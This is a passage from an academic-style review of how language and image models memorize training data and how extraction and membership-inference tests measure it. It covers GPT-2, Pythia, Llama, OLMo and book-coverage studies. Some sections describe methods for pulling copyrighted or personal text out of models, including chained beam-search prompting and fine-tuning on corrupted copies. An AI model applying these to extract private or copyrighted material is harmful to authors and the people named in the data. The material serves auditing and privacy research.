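Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) published the first extraction study of a language model, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They recovered hundreds of training sequences word for word from GPT-2. At first, many of the outputs with the highest probabilities were false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a repeated short phrase. The researchers therefore compared each probability with a second measure of predictability, either the probability from a smaller model or how much a compression program could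 shrink the text, and kept only the outputs that were unexpectedly probable by comparison.

Their formal definition had a related problem. It counted a string as extractable if any prompt made that string the model's most probable continuation. A prompt can contain the string and ask the model to repeat it, so every string could qualify. The researchers noted this in a footnote and avoided the problem by using only short prompts.

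The prefix test uses a prompt fixed in advance. In its standard form, the prompt is only the first 50 tokens of a training passage (the prefix), and the passage counts as extracted if greedy decoding reproduces all of the next 50 (the suffix). Researchers usually repeat this for thousands of random passages and report the share they extract. Developers often publish this figure when they release a model. The test suits base models better than chatbots, which tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it.

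The test's main weakness is that it uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so produces only one output. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the true suffix but missed the 37th, which was the second most probable, and the output then diverged from the original. With the correct 37th token, every later token of the suffix would have ranked first. The test counts this as a failure, even though the model has a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole suffix under ordinary sampling.

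### The chance of a copy within n attempts

Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with the generation probability of the suffix. They assumed top-k sampling with k = 40, which draws each token from the 40 most probable candidates. If p is the probability of the suffix, one attempt misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

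P(at least one copy in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chance c of at least one copy, a user needs

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of producing a copy, the first copy takes 1,000 attempts on average, but 1,000 attempts have only a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. A 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 attempts, or about 3/p for any small p.

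The researchers applied this to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, company correspondence included in The Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of them from Pythia 2.8B, and sampling with no limit on attempts could produce 9.04 percent. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. The choice of test can change which model has the higher extraction rate. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but a lower one under sampling, for every number of attempts.

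Greedy decoding can also overstate what users are likely to see. If a passage counts as extracted only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing across repeated attempts, it takes more than 17 attempts per passage to match Pythia 2.8B's greedy extraction rate.

Given unlimited attempts, a model will eventually produce some text that it never memorized. To check how much this mattered, Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on emails that Pythia had not trained on, from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters. They found that 0.3 percent of these passages had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron passages. The two collections contain different kinds of email, so some of this difference could come from how predictable the writing is.

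The formula also works for diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The order varies from run to run, so Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) average p over several runs in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They prove that filling in the blanks in the same order but in smaller steps cannot make an exact copy less likely, provided that correct context never lowers the probability of the right token. In their tests, diffusion models leaked considerably less personal information than ordinary language models.

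### Near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test is strict, since a model that changes one comma in 50 tokens fails it. A near-verbatim test allows some differences, such as up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, and adds up the probabilities of all continuations within that limit. This sum has too many terms to compute in full, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are more than 10³¹ ways to replace five tokens out of 50.

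*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* computes a lower bound instead. Beam search builds several continuations at once, extending each by one token at every step and keeping only the most probable results. The total probability of a near-verbatim match is at least the sum of the probabilities of the final continuations that fall within the tolerance, since the search may have dropped others. The search takes about as much compute as 20 ordinary samples.

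### Two hundred books and fourteen models

We can learn little about any one work from extraction rates for random passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore tested whole books on 14 models with downloadable weights. They took 200 titles from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked half at random, and the rest included popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

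Nobody outside the companies knows how the training software divided the books into passages, so the researchers used a sliding window. They took 100 tokens from the start of a book, calculated the probability of the last 50 (the suffix) given the first 50, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix.

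Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random Books3 passages by this test, yet it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table gives coverage for two other books at stricter thresholds:

| Model | Book | Suffix probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
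| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on both books. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2 percent even for Llama 3.1 70B. Coverage also differed between models of similar size from different companies. At the 0.1 percent threshold, it was 49.1 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B. Within the Llama family, newer versions usually memorized more than older ones of the same size.

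Low coverage may only mean that the prompts were too short. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent. High coverage doesn't mean that a user could get the book out of the model, because the test supplies the true preceding text for every window. The researchers were able to extract *Harry Potter* without supplying that text each time. Starting from the first few words, they had Llama 3.1 70B generate 50 tokens at a time by beam search and used its output as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their software inserted the next chapter heading. Luo and colleagues note that researchers have also recovered long passages of books from deployed chat products.

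To check the 0.1 percent threshold, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the test on text that the models could not have memorized. Llama's training data ended before 2025, and four books published that year produced no matches apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only one of about 62,000 windows had a probability above 10⁻¹⁶, even with prefixes of up to 800 tokens. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech, which Phi 4 had probably learned elsewhere.

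Because the unseen prose never came close to the 0.1 percent threshold, the threshold avoids false positives by a wide margin, but it presumably also misses much memorized text.

### Comparing with text the model has never seen

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use this kind of check to set the threshold for claiming memorization. They call it a matched comparison. A tester runs the same procedure on training text and on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and claims memorization only when the results on the training text are better than the results on the unseen text can explain.

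Their simplest example is asking a model to repeat a text. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model with public training data, the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data and asked it to repeat each one exactly. It succeeded 70.1 percent of the time, but it also repeated 70.6 percent of openings from articles published after its training cutoff. The comparison shows that it would be a mistake to count these matches as extraction, without any special rule against such prompts.

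A test that looks more rigorous can also count text as memorized when the model could not have seen it in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) proposed searching for a prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation, and counting the quotation as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a slightly looser criterion for success. It worked for a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, where a 14-token prompt produced the 17-token quotation. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The prompt for that remark contained several of its words.

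For passages drawn from a large population, such as Wikipedia articles, the comparison gives a p-value. The tester collects N controls, which are passages chosen in the same way as the passage under test but known to be non-members. Each gets a score, such as its generation probability. Then

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

As with exposure, the calculation works because a non-member's score is equally likely to take any rank. Drawing a canary at random guarantees that the alternatives are comparable, but here the tester has to find comparable text.

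Suppose the tester has 5,000 controls and wants a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The passage must score strictly higher than the fifth-highest control. At most four controls then match or exceed its score, so the p-value is at most 5/5,001, or just under 0.1 percent. The smallest p-value that 5,000 controls can give is 1/5,001, and getting a smaller one requires more controls.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls that the tester might have drawn. With these numbers, the true false-positive rate would lie between about 0.03 and 0.2 percent for 95 percent of such sets. As with canaries, the guarantee also applies to one passage at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false claims.

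### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and its training cutoff in December 2023. Their 5,000 controls came from articles dated 2024. Every prefix had 50 tokens, while the suffix had either 10 or 50. The table gives the results for greedy decoding. The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can certify:

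| Suffix length | Training passages completed | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

About a quarter of the short matches would be expected even if the model had never seen the text, and the comparison doesn't show which ones. This problem nearly disappears for long matches. Even their floor of 0.04 percent is too high, because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

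Generation probabilities show more than greedy decoding does. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as evidence of memorization, because the model could guess many short continuations almost perfectly. A 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After the researchers subtracted the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above each threshold, 1.06 percent remained for the short suffixes and 2.64 percent for the long ones. The 50-token test therefore found more than twice as much memorization, although it had far fewer raw matches.

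The same correction helps separate memorization from predictive skill when researchers compare models of different sizes. Larger models are better at predicting unseen text, which raises their extraction rates even if they memorize no more. After the correction, larger models still seem to memorize more. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the corrected rates for 50-token suffixes were 7.62, 9.08 and 11.38 percent for OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, however, the test could not distinguish the two larger models.

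### Memorized but out of reach

A single book isn't a random sample from a population, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a simpler comparison for books. They paired each of four Books3 titles with a book that the same author published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They scored every window of both, removed quotations of older text from the later book, and set the threshold at its highest remaining score, rounded up to a power of ten. The result has no false-positive rate, because the windows overlap and come from one author's prose. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

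| Book in the training data | Later book used as the control | Threshold | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

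These thresholds are at least 18 orders of magnitude below the 0.1 percent used in the earlier book study. It would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of producing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

In 100,000 attempts per passage, the researchers' example of a realistic limit, the model can produce only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Allowing up to five changed tokens raises this to 18.7 percent. The difference between 12.3 and 68.5 percent consists of passages that the model predicts better than any passage in the later novel but will practically never output by sampling.

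The researchers therefore propose a two-part definition. A passage is extractably memorized if it scores above the threshold from a matched comparison and a fixed procedure generates it within a stated budget with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. A passage that meets only the first condition is memorized but not extractable.

The budget must be measured in compute as well as number of samples, because sampling is not always the most efficient method. For each window of *The Da Vinci Code*, beam search returned 800 continuations using about as much compute as 20 samples. Exact copies among them covered 10.4 percent of the book, and those that sampling would not have found covered 1.8 percent.

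"Memorized" has a weaker meaning here than in Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which requires that someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of about 0.38 per token. That is very high for a passage from a novel, and it is good evidence that the model learned something from the book's wording. But a model with those probabilities will depart from the text within a few words on most attempts. A passage needs an average of about 0.81 per token to be reachable within 100,000 attempts. The 68.5 percent figure is best read as the share of the book that left a detectable trace, and the 12.3 percent figure as the share that users could recover by sampling if they already had the text before it.

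### When the controls do not match

Imperfect controls can bias the result in either direction. Controls that contain training text score too high, which raises the threshold and makes the test miss memorized passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised the corrected rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting. The later books had a similar problem because of quotations. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and one well-known passage like that could push the threshold close to 1. The same kind of contamination may explain some reports of models completing text that was supposedly not in their training data.

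The opposite error, finding memorization where there is none, is more dangerous for anyone making an accusation. It happens when the controls are harder to predict than the training text for some reason other than memorization, which makes the threshold too low. The controls may be harder to predict because they are newer. Wikipedia articles from 2024 cover people and events that appear less in the training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff, which could make their wording less predictable even if the model had memorized no articles. A model may also have been trained on many summaries and reviews of *The Da Vinci Code* but none of *The Secret of Secrets*. Choosing two novels from the same series removes differences in style and some differences in characters, but not this difference in training data. Such differences are unlikely to explain the whole result, given the large margins in the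 table, but they could account for some of the passages just above the threshold.

Some texts can have no good control. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other mysteries or general English prose that the model has not seen. The researchers accept such comparisons if the tester says how loosely the controls match. A tester can also choose a stricter threshold, such as the highest of several thresholds from different books. For example, applying 10⁻²¹ to all four books can only lower their coverage.

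### Text placed before the prefix

Prefix tests normally give the model only the prefix. In everyday use, a prompt often contains other material, such as instructions or documents that software has retrieved to help the model answer. Some earlier work suggested that retrieved documents make leaks less likely, since the model can draw on them instead of its memory.

In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a document before a prefix changes how extractable its suffix is. They used 50,000 random web passages from The Pile and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They calculated the probability of each 32-token suffix three times: after the prefix alone, after the prefix preceded by the most closely related document from a separate collection, and after the prefix preceded by the least related one. They counted a suffix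 as extractable if its probability was above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million.

Most extractable passages remained extractable in all three conditions. Nearly all the passages that changed status had started close to the threshold. Extra text caused more passages to switch from passing the test to failing it than the reverse, so the total fell, as in the earlier work. But some passages became extractable only when another document came first, and a test with bare prefixes would have missed them. The differences shrank as the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens, presumably because a longer prefix identifies the passage well enough by itself.

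A result near the threshold therefore depends on the particular prompt as much as on the passage. All three conditions used the same cutoff of one in nine million, but placing a document before the prefix can also change how predictable unseen text is. For a matched comparison, the tester would have to place the same kinds of documents before the controls and set a separate threshold for each condition.

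## Telling remembered text from predicted text

A matched comparison estimates how many of a model's matches come from prediction alone, but it doesn't show what any single match owes to memory. Suppose a model correctly completes three items from its training data:

- a table of contents that starts "Part I, Part II, Part III" and runs to Part X
- the lines that follow "I still have a dream" in Martin Luther King's speech
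- a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits

The model doesn't need to remember the table of contents, because it can continue the count. It must have memorized the key, because nothing in the prompt narrows down the 10³⁸ possibilities. King's words also have to come from memory, since he could have gone on in many other ways. But many websites carry the speech, so a model that hadn't trained on one of them could still have learned it from the others. Showing that a model remembers a passage therefore doesn't show that it learned the passage from a given document.

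### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a way to measure what a model owes to one document. They train some models with the document x and others without it, and compare how well the two groups predict it:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x with x in the training data − average accuracy on x without it

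Accuracy here is the share of tokens that a model ranks first given the true preceding text. For the table of contents, both averages are close to 1, so the score is close to zero. For the random key, models that never saw it get about one digit in 16 right by guessing, so the score can reach about 0.94.

One pair of models is not enough, because chance differences between training runs obscure the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three datasets. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of the other 300, so the same 400 models could score every document. Groups of only about 100 models gave similar rankings, but even 100 training runs would be far too expensive for a large commercial model.

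Among news articles, unusual text scored highest. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. An automated notice about stock options scored only 0.04. A model could learn its wording from similar notices about other companies, which differed only in names and numbers.

Heavily duplicated text tends to score low for the same reason. About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). If an article has ten near-duplicates, a model trained on a random quarter of the data without that article has only about a 6 percent chance (0.75¹⁰) of missing all ten. The other 94 percent of models "without" the article have trained on at least one near-duplicate. A low score then means that the article itself made little difference, even if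 every model can reproduce the text.

The result therefore depends on how much the researchers leave out:

| Text that the model completes | After training without this document | After training without any copy or near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Table of contents | Still completes it | Still completes it |
| King's speech | Still completes it | Fails |
| Random key that occurs in one document | Fails | Fails |

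### Deleting texts and retraining

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tried to remove every copy of a text from the training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the texts where it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 texts this way. They deleted all exact occurrences of these 50-token texts from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

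The new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted texts word for word. Liu and colleagues then used a stricter filter, which deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the texts. This lowered the figure to about 1 percent but removed 31 percent of the training data, compared with 0.05 percent for exact deletion.

Many of the texts that survived exact deletion came from templates. One was from a genealogy website that asks the same questions about every surname. Another was from a presentation-sharing site, where the transcript begins by repeating the title, so the model could copy the answer from the prompt. Famous quotations also survived. After the strict filter, most of the remaining texts were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers randomly chose a few surviving texts and found near-duplicates of each one in the training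 data.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment with a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Many of the texts the model could complete before the deletion were licenses and other boilerplate, which often exist in slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this weakness. They took texts newer than the models, such as part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one method, they replaced about half of the tokens at random, a different half each time. After fine-tuning on these versions of one text, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original word for word. Another method, cutting a text into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens, mostly failed.

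Researchers concluded that no single length of shared text can define whether something was in the training data. A short threshold counts common phrases as matches, and a long one misses altered copies from which the model can still learn the text. They suggest measuring similarity in other ways and treating groups of similar texts as one unit.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that near-duplicates count as members of the training set, since a model that has trained on one has seen the content. On this view, completing a text after its exact copies have been removed is ordinary memorization and no evidence against extraction tests. The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Liu (2025) says in his conference slides, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, that a successful completion is still strong evidence that the text was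 in the training data.

The reply works for templates and quotations if the tolerance is wide enough. Liu and colleagues accepted near-duplicates up to 19 edits away, while near-verbatim extraction tests often allow only five, so some survivors might count as members under one rule and non-members under the other. The reply doesn't explain the Roman numerals, which a model can continue without a near-duplicate in its training data. For those, a tester needs a comparison with similar counting sequences that the model hasn't seen, which it would continue just as well.

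The experiment also matters for methods that try to make a trained model forget a text, which researchers usually judge against a model retrained without that text. If the retrained model can still produce the text, matching that model does not prevent the output.

### A test on a single model

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining by comparing prompts instead of models. They ask whether a suffix s is much more likely after its own prefix p than after other text:

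ratio = P(s | p) / P(s)

To estimate P(s), they prompt the model with 5,000 random passages from its training data and average the probability it assigns to s after each one. They call a sequence memorized only if P(s | p) is above one threshold and the ratio is above another. The second threshold is the average ratio for sequences known to be easy to predict.

They applied this to Meta's OPT and Llama models. For the largest ones, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that passed the first threshold failed the second. Four-token names, many of them of countries and politicians, failed most often. The name of the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski scored low after the words "special prosecutor", while a product listing for a computer power supply scored high. In a sample of 1,000 sequences that each occur exactly once in The Pile, about 40 percent also failed, which is possible because a sequence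 can be unique as a whole and still end in common wording.

To check the metric against counterfactual memorization, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 sequences and retrained a small model without each one in turn. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71. But they removed only the exact prefix-suffix pair and left the same names elsewhere, so both measures count widely repeated wording as common.

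The ratio measures how closely a suffix is tied to its prefix, which is not quite the same as memorization. A license notice can follow many different openings, so it may get a low ratio even though the model could not have predicted its wording without memorizing it. The table of contents gets a huge ratio even though it is predictable, because "Part IV, Part V" is almost certain after its own prefix and very unlikely after a random web page. Only the second threshold can exclude it, and Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. The metric is most useful for short names and phrases that are likely in many places. Its failure rate of 55 to 90 percent does not measure the share of earlier memorization claims that were wrong.

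### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization in bits. A program that uses a language model to compress text needs about −log₂(P) bits for a passage with probability P. They compare the model under test with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language, usually a larger one trained on much more data:

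memorized bits = log₂(P under the tested model / P under the reference model)

A negative result counts as zero. The table of contents scores about zero because both models predict it. A key of 32 hexadecimal digits contains 128 bits, so it scores 128 if the model recites it with certainty. King's speech would score close to zero if the reference model had memorized it too, so this method treats a famous text as general knowledge.

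The researchers measured the most a model can store by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits of information. The models memorized small datasets completely, but with larger datasets the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

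These figures depend on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels instead of random text and got about 0.78 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on very small datasets of real text could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset approached the model's capacity, predictions on new text got worse. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved quickly. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to use the same weights for patterns that many passages share, and those patterns also help it predict new text.

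Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Morris and colleagues attribute all the remaining completions to generalization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that the unseen passages may include near-duplicates of training text, in which case some completions of both training and unseen passages reflect memorization. Either way, the equal rates mean that training on the exact passage gave no measurable advantage on average.

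This average comes from data without duplicates, so it does not apply to repeated text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could store about 250 billion bits. Spread evenly over its roughly 15 trillion training tokens, that is less than 0.02 bits per token, far too little to reproduce any text verbatim. But even at a generous 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs only about 300,000 bits, or around a millionth of the capacity. The model therefore can't memorize most of its training data, but it has room for a few thousand books that appear often enough.

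### From copying to generalizing in image models

Image generators show a similar shift. They reproduce their training pictures when the training set is small and stop when it exceeds a certain size, which depends on the model. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that found this and shows that training time also matters.

Researchers trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, without captions. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With 4 million parameters, the network needed about 100,000 training steps to generate good faces, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, after about 300 steps for each picture in the set, so it would start at around 300,000 steps with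 1,000 pictures and around 3 million with 10,000. A developer who stops training after the network generates good faces but before copying begins gets good new pictures and almost no copies, even if the network is large enough to memorize the whole set.

The larger the training set, the more times the network must see each picture before it starts copying. Each step used at most 512 pictures, so the network saw each picture less often when the set was larger, which could by itself have explained the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using every picture in every step, which made the number of exposures per picture the same for all sets, and copying still started later with larger sets.

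In their explanation, the perfect solution to the training task would only copy the training pictures, and at low noise levels it changes abruptly from one picture to the next. Neural networks learn smooth functions first, and a smooth version of the solution produces faces in general. The abrupt changes take longer to learn, especially when there are many pictures. Above a certain number of pictures, a network of a given size cannot represent these changes, so it will not memorize the set however long it trains.

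These results are consistent with the finding that Stable Diffusion copies heavily duplicated pictures. The face experiments varied the number of pictures without duplicating any of them. A network trained on a large dataset can generalize on most pictures and still copy the few that are duplicated often. The experiments also used small networks, with at most 16 million parameters, and mostly a simpler training algorithm than developers normally use.

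### Does accuracy require memorization?

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a reason to expect that preventing memorization altogether would make models less accurate, even if they can generalize without copying. The paper is about classification, where a model assigns a label to each item, on data with a long tail of rare types.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 bird photographs, and 1,000 of them each show a species that appears only once. Some of these species are so rare that the model will probably never be shown them again. Others make up about one in 10,000 of all bird photographs, so they will appear occasionally. A single photograph doesn't show which kind of species it is. Memorizing a label that is never needed again does no harm, but without the label the model will misclassify the species each time it reappears. If all 1,000 species were the kind that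 reappear, a model that ignored single examples could get up to 10 percent of new photographs wrong. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorize all 1,000 labels, including the useless ones.

The argument depends on how common such rare types are. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *SoK* (2023) adds that classifiers can memorize low-quality and mislabeled examples as strongly as useful ones, so a high memorization score doesn't identify the examples worth keeping. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) is more favourable to Feldman, arguing that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

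Zhang and colleagues used their 400 models to measure how much training on one document improved predictions on another. Documents with low memorization scores had little influence on any single test document, as Feldman's theory suggests. But influence also dropped for documents with scores above 0.4, many of which were badly formatted. The strongest effects were between nearly identical documents, such as two websites' versions of a report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI. Memorizing an article mostly helped the model predict another copy of that article. However, the test sets were much smaller than the training sets, so they may have lacked the documents that other memorized articles would have helped the model predict.

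Shah and colleagues adapted Feldman's argument to image generators. In a very noisy picture, rare types are hard to tell from common ones, so memorizing them brings little benefit. Memorizing helps only in the last denoising steps, which add fine detail. Shah and colleagues therefore made one noisy version of each training picture. They trained the network on only these versions for high noise levels and on the clean pictures, as usual, for low noise levels. The resulting models copied much less with no loss of image quality, so most of the copying had not been necessary for good pictures.

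Feldman's argument is about rare examples, so it doesn't apply to boilerplate either, since a license that occurs 700,000 times isn't rare. Knowing the license's wording helps the model predict other files that contain it, but little else. Removing repeated passages from C4 did not make Lee and colleagues' model noticeably worse at predicting new text. Feldman's argument also concerns labels, and a model can learn the content of a rare document without being able to reproduce it word for word. The argument supports keeping rare examples in the training data, but it doesn't justify accepting models that reproduce licenses or novels.

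## What an audit of a model's training data can establish

A novelist, a news publisher or a regulator who audits a model may want to know whether a text was in its training data, how much of the text the model can reproduce, or whether the developer has removed the text from the dataset. These are separate questions, because a model may be unable to reproduce any of a novel it was trained on, and an older model may still reproduce a novel that the developer has since deleted from its dataset.

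An auditor's access limits what an audit can establish. Many companies let outsiders see only a model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each token in a text, and a few developers publish the training data.

| Question | Outputs only | Token probabilities | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the item in the training data? | Yes, if the model recites a long, distinctive part of it or a planted string; otherwise unclear | Weaker traces become detectable, but the auditor needs sound comparison texts | A search settles it, if it also covers near-duplicates |
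| How much of it can the model produce? | Repeated prompting gives a minimum | The auditor can calculate the chance of each passage | A search shows which passages to test, but not what the model does with them |
| Has the developer removed it? | A recited passage shows that removal failed; a failed attempt does not show that it worked | The auditor can check whether the text is now as improbable as similar unseen text | A search shows whether the item is gone from the data for the next model |

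### Membership inference by loss

An auditor who cannot search the training data can try membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in that data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a model to recognize how a classifier's predictions on its training records differ from its predictions on other records. One of their datasets contained hospital discharges, where membership itself is sensitive because it reveals that someone was a patient.

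A simpler method uses only the loss. Training lowers a model's loss on its training items, so an item with a low loss is more likely to be one of them. The auditor chooses a threshold τ and calls an item x a member if

loss(x) < τ

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) presents this as its introductory example. Its weakness is that predictable text has a low loss anyway. Stronger methods therefore compare the observed loss with the losses of other models, some trained on x and some not:

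ratio = likelihood of this loss if the model trained on x / likelihood of this loss if it did not

This comparison accounts for how predictable x is, because both likelihoods are for the same text. But someone has to train the other models, which is impractical when the audited model is a large commercial one.

Even recent tests detect little ordinary text when the false-positive rate is kept low. With that rate at 0.1 percent, the 2026 Wikipedia test by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues identified only about 2.7 percent of the passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on. Repetition makes detection much easier. In the goldfish-loss experiments, where each passage had 50 copies, the figure was over 60 percent.

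A test with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags if few of the tested passages were in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 passages, 1,000 of which were in the training data. The Wikipedia test would flag about 27 of those 1,000 and about 99 of the other 99,000, so nearly four in five of the flagged passages would not have been in the training data.

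### Successes that came from the date

Some researchers have reported much better results on finished models, but their two groups of texts often differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. Without access to the training data, they typically treated articles from before the model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of such non-members, including an article about the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in early 2023. A program that only looked for the year 2023 could sort many of these articles correctly without using the model.

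Differences in topic or style can have the same effect, as they can in matched comparisons. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that several studies have found such differences in the standard tests of membership inference, and that existing attacks mostly stop working when researchers remove the differences.

### Why a low loss is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues go further and argue that no such attack, including any future one, can prove that a commercial model trained on a given text. Their argument has five steps:

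1. Evidence of membership is convincing only if it has a low false-positive rate. The model's behavior must be unlikely for a model that did not train on the text.
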